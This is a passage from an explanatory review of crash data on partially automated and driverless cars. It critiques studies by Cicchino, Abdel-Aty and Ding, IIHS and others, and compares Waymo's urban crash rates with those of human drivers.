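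On limited-access roads alone, Nissans with partial automation had about a quarter fewer crashes of both kinds, and both results are borderline statistically significant. The BMW result is compatible with anything from about a third fewer crashes to 17% more.

### The same advantage where the system is seldom usable

The right-hand column helps check whether partial automation caused the lower crash rate in the left-hand column. If it did, the difference should shrink or disappear on roads where drivers can hardly use it. Nissan's lane centring worked above 37 mph (60 km/h), and at lower speeds only while following another vehicle. Adaptive cruise control could work in slow traffic, but drivers rarely use it on local streets. The rate ratio should therefore have been close to 1 on roads with limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less.

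Instead, the advantage was at least as large on the slow roads. There, Nissans with partial automation had 43% fewer rear-end crashes than those with only emergency braking, compared with 26% fewer on the fast roads. Something other than partial automation must explain most of the difference on the slow roads, and it could also explain the difference on the fast roads.

People who paid for ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's optional partial automation, may have been more careful drivers, which could explain their lower crash rate. Headlights could also explain it, because they differed between Rogues in ways that Cicchino's data did not record. Before adjustment, Nissans with partial automation had 5.9 lane-departure crashes per 100 million miles in daylight, compared with 6.7 for those with lane keeping assistance alone. In darkness and twilight, the figures were 2.6 and 4.4. Better headlights could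 explain the larger difference at night, when there is no obvious reason for a system that follows lane markings to help so much more.

A rough correction shows how much is at stake. Suppose the slow-road ratio measures only how these drivers and cars differ from the others. Dividing by it removes that difference from the fast-road result:

rear-end crashes: 0.74 / 0.57 = 1.30

lane-departure crashes: 0.75 / 0.69 = 1.09

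The apparent benefit disappears. These figures are too imprecise to show that the system caused crashes. If the two rear-end results are independent, the interval around 1.30 runs from about 0.8 to 2.0.

The check is also limited, because Cicchino knew how many miles each group of cars had covered but not on which roads. People who do a lot of motorway driving are likely buyers of a motorway assistant, so owners of cars with partial automation plausibly drive more of their miles on limited-access roads, and fewer on slow roads, than other owners do. If, to use invented figures, they drove 40% of their miles on limited-access roads and other owners 30%, the true rear-end ratio per mile on those roads would be 0.74 × 30 / 40 = 0.56, a much larger benefit than the published 0.74. If the shares on slow roads were 20% and 25%, the slow-road ratio would rise from 0.57 to 0.71.

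The road-type test therefore leaves no reason to attribute the lower crash rate to the system, but it does not show that the system has no effect. Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. She notes that both systems were early designs and that current ones may differ.

### What insurers' records add

Insurance claims include many minor collisions that the police never record. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of Cicchino's institute, has compared claims for cars with and without various systems. For the Rogue, emergency braking and its warning cut claims for damage to other people's property by 8%. Neither adaptive cruise control nor partial automation reduced them further.

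These claims fell by 13% for BMWs with emergency braking and by 25% for those that also had adaptive cruise control. Adding partial automation did not reduce them further. Cicchino found that the cars with adaptive cruise control had a better emergency brake, which could explain the larger reduction.

The choice of comparison explains much of the disagreement about these studies. In *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*, a review by staff of the consulting firm Exponent, Lennox, Scully and colleagues (2024) report that Tesla, BMW and Audi cars with partial automation had significantly fewer claims of at least one type than similar cars without it. They conclude that every significant result published so far points towards lower risk. But cars with partial automation usually have other safety systems too, and comparing them with cars that lack those systems measures the effect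 of the whole package rather than what continuous steering adds. Cicchino's comparison is better for measuring the added effect of steering, and the BMW claims showed no measurable effect.

Newer claims data have the same problem. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports the institute's March 2026 finding that cars with emergency braking alone had 13% fewer property damage claims, while cars with a large bundle of features had up to 39% fewer. The bundle included lane keeping assistance and adaptive cruise control, but also pedestrian detection, automatic high beams and emergency braking in reverse. Braking in reverse could prevent many car-park collisions, which make up a larger share of insurance claims than of police reports. The 39% reduction therefore cannot be credited to shared steering.

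### A low ceiling

Partial automation could prevent only a small share of all crashes even if it worked perfectly. In 2021, rear-end and unintentional lane-departure crashes of the kinds Cicchino studied that happened on interstate highways made up 6% of all police-reported crashes in the US. If crashes were spread evenly over interstate miles and drivers had the system on for half of those miles, it could affect 3% of all crashes. Preventing half of those would reduce the national total by 1.5%.

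Emergency braking further limits how many crashes partial automation can prevent. It already prevents about half of rear-end crashes, so lane centring and adaptive cruise control can help only with the rest, which include crashes at high speed and crashes into motorcycles or lorries. Partial automation could in principle avoid some of these by keeping a longer gap, which emergency braking cannot do. But it relies on similar sensors and may fail to detect the same vehicles.

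Lane keeping assistance could prevent more deaths than partial automation, even if its effect is smaller, because it is used more widely. It also works on ordinary rural roads, whereas drivers turn on partial automation on only a few roads. Of the 6,836 fatal US crashes in 2022 in which a single car drove off the road, 5,178 happened where the speed limit was at least 40 mph (64 km/h), roughly the speed at which many lane keeping systems become active. Most new cars now have lane keeping assistance. Their share grew from 9% in model year 2016 to 79% in 2023, according to the industry data that Scharber used.

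### Was the system on?

The PARTS studies, Cicchino's study and the insurance comparisons all record whether a car had a system, not whether it was on when the car crashed. This mixes together three groups of miles: those driven with the system on, those driven with it off, and those on roads where it cannot work. The effect of using the system then becomes diluted:

measured rate ratio = 1 − share of relevant miles with the system on × reduction while it is on

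If drivers used partial automation for 30% of their motorway miles and it cut crashes by a third during those miles, cars with the system would have a rate ratio of 1 − 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.90. A study would need about 700 crashes among these cars to have a good chance of detecting the difference, even with an unlimited number of comparison cars. Cicchino's study included 69 lane-departure crashes for Nissans with partial automation and 72 for BMWs. An equally large harmful effect would be just as hard to detect, so the lack of a significant increase in crashes is not evidence that partial automation is safe.

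Lennox and colleagues found only two published studies that linked crashes to whether partial automation was in use. Both relied on data from the manufacturer.

Leslie and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System*, studied General Motors' Super Cruise, a hands-free system that trades control with the driver. They first compared Cadillacs with and without Super Cruise on limited-access roads and found no significant difference in crashes. They then compared the share of crashes that happened with the system on to the share expected from how much drivers used it. This is a much more direct test, but they had only eight relevant crashes. If the system had no effect on safety and drivers used it for 30% of their miles on those roads, there would be a 6% chance that all eight crashes happened with it off. Even that result would have just missed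 the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Tesla publishes crash rates for its cars with and without Autopilot in use, which provides far more crashes to analyse. The raw comparison is misleading because people use Autopilot mainly on motorways. In 2021, US interstates carried 26% of all miles driven but had only 10% of crashes, so their crash rate per mile was 0.10 / 0.26 = 0.38 of the national average. A system with no effect on safety would appear to cut crashes by 62% compared with average driving if people used it only on interstates.

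Goodall (2024), in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*, corrected for this by estimating what the crash rate without Autopilot would be if those miles had the same mix of roads as the Autopilot miles. The two rates were closer than in Tesla's figures. Lennox and colleagues later applied his method to newer Tesla data and still found a significantly lower rate with Autopilot on. In their fitted model, the rate was about 21% lower at the start of the period, and the difference grew over time. They note that they did not correct for the use of Autopilot on other roads, which may have made its rate look slightly too high.

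This is the most favourable result for partial automation so far, but even after correcting for the type of road, the miles driven with and without Autopilot are not comparable. Drivers use such systems less on bends and in other demanding conditions, which biases the comparison in Autopilot's favour. The bias grows if a driver takes over in the last seconds before a crash and the record counts the car as manually driven from that moment, because the automation's error is then counted as the driver's.

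A fairer comparison would match miles driven with the system on to miles with it off, on the same stretch of road, in similar traffic and weather, and with the same drivers. It would also record whether the driver, the system or both were steering in the seconds before each crash, and whether the driver's force on the wheel added to the motor's or switched it off. Without that last detail, even a very large study could show whether a product prevents crashes but not whether shared control is the reason. PARTS has begun to use data sent by vehicles, and Tesla is now among the 13 manufacturers that have contributed to its research. But PARTS's published estimates for lane systems are still based on which features each car had when it left the factory.

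## Crash reports and in-car recordings by driving condition

Studies that compare the crash rates of cars with and without a system at most distinguish fast roads from slow ones. The theory predicts how each form of control performs as driving gets harder, so testing it on real roads requires a measure of difficulty, a record of who or what was steering, and enough driving to count crashes. No field study has yet had all three.

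### Wipers and headlights as measures of complexity

The European project i-DREAMS fitted vehicles with cameras and sensors and recorded about 19,000 trips by 80 drivers, who drove trucks in Belgium, private cars in Germany and buses in Portugal. Roussou, Garefalakis and colleagues (2023) used the recordings in *Examination of the Effect of Task Complexity and Coping Capacity* to estimate how the complexity of driving relates to risk. The equipment could warn drivers but did not steer or brake, so the results concern the theory's curve for manual driving, not its curves for shared or traded control.

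The researchers inferred complexity from signals that were easy to record: wipers for rain, high beams for darkness, and the clock for day, dusk or night. They had no data on road type, traffic or weather for the German cars, so they measured complexity only by time of day and trip length. By this measure, a long night drive on an empty motorway is more complex than a ten-minute drive through a crowded city centre at noon.

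The analysis used drivers' deviation from the project's definition of normal driving as a proxy for risk. That definition set limits on acceleration for the trucks, speeding for the cars and the gap to the vehicle ahead for the buses. The analysis did not include crashes.

The direction of the result is hard to establish because the statistical model treats risk as a hidden quantity, and high values can mean either danger or safety. Researchers have to work out which from the measurements.

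- For the Belgian trucks, high values went with normal driving, so Roussou and colleagues read the quantity as "inverse risk". On this reading, trucks were driven more safely as complexity rose.
- For the German cars, high values went with speeding, and risk rose with complexity. Yet the article also calls this quantity inverse risk at one point.
- For the Portuguese buses, the quantity pointed the same way as for the trucks, which should again mean safer driving. The article says in one place that risk increased and in another that drivers were more careful.

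Roussou and colleagues conclude that inverse risk rose with complexity and that this means more risk, but higher inverse risk would mean less risk. Only the German data clearly link complexity to higher risk, and in those data complexity meant driving late or far. Roussou and colleagues suggest that the truck drivers compensated for rain by slowing down, but in a simpler analysis in the same article, truck drivers exceeded the speed limit more often in the rain.

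The British part of the project gave a more consistent result. Papazikou, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking the relationship between task complexity and driving risk*, followed 54 car drivers over 18 weeks and about 14,400 trips. Greater task complexity was associated with riskier gaps to the car ahead in all four phases of the trial. In the first phase, when drivers received no warnings, risk rose by 0.41 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in complexity.

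However, the strongest indicator of complexity in this model was the number of warnings for crossing the right-hand lane line. In Britain, these warnings usually occur when the driver is overtaking. Drivers often close up on a slower car before pulling out, so the warnings could coincide with short following distances however difficult the road was. Papazikou and colleagues also had no record of whether drivers were on a motorway or an ordinary road, which affects both speed and following distance.

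Both studies fitted straight-line relationships, so they could not have found the upside-down U that the theory proposes for manual driving, even if it exists.

### What odds of 5.25 at dusk mean

Crash reports record the conditions more directly. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, collected reports of 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation (1,099 with Level 4 and 1,001 with Level 2, or partial, automation) and 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. They report that automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash than human-driven vehicles in most conditions, but 5.25 times the odds at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times when turning.

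These odds come from only 548 Level 4 crashes in California. For each one, Abdel-Aty and Ding selected five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same place, or at a similar place within five miles, and controlled for the day of the week and the time of day. This matching keeps the effect of a busy junction or rush hour from being mistaken for an effect of automation. They then looked for features that distinguish the automated vehicle's crash from the five others in its set.

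In medicine, a case-control study compares people who have a disease with people who do not. Here, both groups had crashed. The odds therefore describe how the mix of crashes differs between automated and human-driven vehicles, not how likely either is to crash. Invented figures for two groups that drive the same distance in the same conditions show the difference:

| | Crashes in daylight | Crashes at dusk |
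|---|---|---|
| Human-driven vehicles | 100 | 10 |
| Automated vehicles | 10 | 5 |

The odds ratio for dusk is (5 / 10) / (10 / 100) = 5, close to the published figure, even though the automated vehicles in this example have 90% fewer crashes in daylight and 50% fewer at dusk. For the same reason, an odds ratio below 1 doesn't prove that automated vehicles are safer. Abdel-Aty and Ding explain that they compared kinds of crashes with each other, not crashes with safe driving, but they still conclude that automated vehicles are safer in most situations.

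The figure for dawn and dusk is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 10.8. Because the researchers matched crashes by time of day, many dusk crashes had other dusk crashes as their controls, and such sets cannot be used to estimate the effect of light. In the full data, dawn and dusk accounted for a smaller share of the automated vehicles' crashes (3.5%) than of the human drivers' (4.9%). The result for turning is more reliable, with an interval from 1.4 to 2.8. Turning across traffic is also a better example of complex driving, since the car has to predict what several other road users will do. One explanation Abdel-Aty and Ding offer is that automated vehicles hesitate when they turn and other drivers run into them.

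Combining Level 2 and Level 4 crashes can produce figures that are accurate for neither. Overall, 11% of the automated vehicles' crashes happened in rain, compared with 5% of the human drivers'. But the share was almost 14 percentage points higher for Level 2 than for Level 4, which implies about 18% for Level 2 and between 4% and 5% for Level 4. The high Level 2 figure may be weak evidence about automation, because the Level 2 reports came from a national database, whereas the human-driven crashes all came from California, where it rains less than in much of the country.

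Abdel-Aty and Ding left Level 2 out of the matched analysis, so the odds of 5.25 and 1.98 contain no evidence about shared control. Including Level 2 would not have isolated the effect of shared control, because the category covers both systems that share steering with the driver and systems that do not. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's article *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop centring the car.

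### Where drivers use automation

In-car recordings can show when a system is on. Reagan, Hu and colleagues (2019) lent volunteers a car for four weeks for *Measuring adult drivers' use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation*. The car was either a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control or a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation. Drivers used automation most on motorways and similar roads, where the Range Rover's cruise control was on for about 40% of the miles.

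The quality of the software also affected how much drivers used automation. IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* reports that Pilot Assist was on for 11% of the Volvo's motorway miles before a software update and 20% after. The roads had not become easier, so how much people use a system is a poor measure of how complex they find the driving.

Some drivers also used automation for a fairly large share of their miles on roads where the owner's manual advised against it. This slightly weakens Cicchino's check on slow roads, which assumed that drivers rarely use partial automation there.

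Driving automation was much less likely to be on in bends, even on motorways. In *Use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation on horizontal curves*, Hu, Cicchino and colleagues (2022) compared the sharpest bends, with a radius below about 700 metres, with straight or nearly straight stretches, after accounting for traffic. On the sharpest bends, Pilot Assist was 74.6% less likely to be on. Adaptive cruise control was 66.3% less likely to be on in the Volvo and 71.6% less likely in the Range Rover. The sample was only 39 drivers and four cars, according to *Just Around the ‘Bend* in the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag.

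At 110 km/h, a bend with a radius of 700 metres produces a sideways acceleration of about 1.3 metres per second squared, roughly half that in the 60-metre bend from Huang and colleagues' simulations, so these bends are not extreme. Yet drivers' use of Pilot Assist, which de Winter and colleagues classify as haptic shared control, fell slightly more in them than use of adaptive cruise control, a traded system. According to the theory, shared control should remain useful as roads get harder, but it can't help if it is off. The recordings do not establish whether drivers switched it off because they distrusted it or because it steered badly in bends.

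This pattern can make an ineffective system look safe. Suppose that sharp bends make up a tenth of motorway miles and have three times the crash rate of straight stretches. Suppose also that drivers have a system on for 40% of the straight miles and 10% of the miles in bends. Even if the system had no effect, there would be 18% fewer crashes per mile with it on than with it off. These figures are invented, but the drop in use matches what Hu and colleagues found for Pilot Assist.

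As drivers got used to partial automation, they reported more activities unrelated to driving, and recordings showed that the system warned them more often (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2023). Trust in the system did not seem to affect how attentive they were, so correcting excessive trust may not be enough to keep drivers watching the road.

If drivers become less attentive mainly on easy roads, where the automation makes few errors, the harm may be limited. The theory's case for traded control on simple roads depends on this. But an easy road can become hard within seconds, as when the car ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped one. A driver who chose a quiet road for using automation may be least prepared for this.

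### What automated vehicles run into

Driving tasks that are hard for a machine can be easy for a person. In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, Espeland (2026) reviewed crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA, mostly about Level 4 vehicles. In 144 of the 1,437 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, the automated vehicle drove forwards into something, with no other moving vehicle involved. It hit stationary or miscellaneous objects in 77% of these crashes and pedestrians or animals in 15%.

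One vehicle drove into a chain hanging across part of a car park, and another hit debris that lodged in a wheel well and caught fire. Most people would call a car park with a chain across it a simple environment, but it was evidently hard for these vehicles. However, companies had to report even very light contact for most of this period, while a person who brushes a chain is unlikely to tell anyone, so the reports cannot show that automation hits such objects more often than people do.

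Espeland also reports crashes separately for vehicles with and without a safety driver. In same-direction sideswipes, the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in 8 of 242 crashes with no safety driver and in 8 of 24 crashes in which a safety driver had deliberately taken over. This difference does not necessarily mean that taking over caused the crashes, since safety drivers take over when something already looks wrong, and the numbers are small.

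Investigations of single crashes give more detail but are hard to use as a test. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, mention two by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The first covers a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber development vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. The second, opened recently, concerns a driverless-capable Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

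A school zone is complex in the everyday sense because children are hard to predict. The theory instead defines complexity by what the automation can handle. Any place where the automation fails therefore counts as complex, even a quiet road, so no crash of this kind could contradict the theory. To test the theory, investigators would have to rate the setting without knowing that a crash had happened there. They would also need to know how often similar cars pass through similar places safely.

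### Driverless cars in four cities

Teoh and colleagues provide the best evidence on automation in city traffic, because they could calculate crash rates per mile. Their study, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. It excludes motorways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars.

The main difficulty was that companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Of these crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

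| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than the human drivers did, but adjusting for this barely changes the result. At each area's human crash rate, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer. If the researchers, in judging which crashes to count, had missed half of those that people would have reported, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than the human rate.

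Waymo cars had injury crashes 81% less often, but this overstates how much safer the cars are for the people in them, because nearly half of those that crashed had no one inside to be hurt.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers was much smaller on San Francisco's dense streets than in Phoenix, but this is weak evidence that automation does worse as complexity rises. Most of the gap comes from the human drivers, whose recorded crash rate was almost twice as high in Phoenix. Arizona's threshold for reporting damage was $300, compared with $1,000 in California. The San Francisco figure for human drivers also covers Oakland and other surrounding places where Waymo did not operate. Waymo's own crash rate was 42% higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but with 25 and 31 crashes, chance could explain the difference.

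Other comparisons by condition have the same problem as the odds at dusk. In the dark, Waymo had 41% of its crashes and the human drivers had 27% of theirs, but nobody has published how many miles each drove in the dark. Robotaxis may simply work more at night. Shares of crashes can also mislead when comparing crash types. Side-on and angled collisions, which are typical of junctions, made up 36% of Waymo's crashes and 29% of the human drivers'. A method that compares only crashes would therefore find higher odds for Waymo, with an odds ratio of about 1.4, even though Waymo had 61% fewer of these collisions per mile than the human drivers.

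The human drivers included people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the study does not show that Waymo's cars drive better than an alert, careful person. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### Does city traffic need a human at the wheel?

Waymo's record contradicts the general claim that complex traffic needs a person at the wheel. The theory's curves favour shared or manual control on city streets with junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, yet Waymo's driverless cars crashed much less often than people did on such streets. The record still leaves room for a conditional claim that a driver is needed where a particular system makes too many errors. De Winter and colleagues meant the claim in this conditional sense. They expected the curve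 for automation to move towards harder roads as technology improved, and for Waymo's cars in these areas it has moved a long way.

The result does not extend to every driverless car. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and companies with a good record have more reason to do so. Cruise, its main competitor in San Francisco, stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because they had no comparable mileage data.

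It applies even less to supervised systems. Waymo's cars have no driver to correct their errors, although staff can assist them remotely. A manufacturer can sell partial automation that errs far more often, because the driver is supposed to catch the errors. The safety of such a car therefore depends on how many errors the driver misses.

Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes, or one such crash in about 5 million miles (8 million km). If a supervised system made a dangerous error once in 50,000 km, its drivers would have to correct more than 99% of these errors to match that rate. In the Gothenburg test-track experiment, 28% of supervising drivers hit the obstacle.

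Waymo's record also doesn't measure shared control directly, because no human driver shared control with the automation. But it does change what shared control would have to achieve. A driver who is already steering can prevent crashes when the automation is unreliable, but may mostly interfere when the automation handles a street well alone, as happened with the stronger motors in the motorcycle experiment by Sarabia and colleagues.
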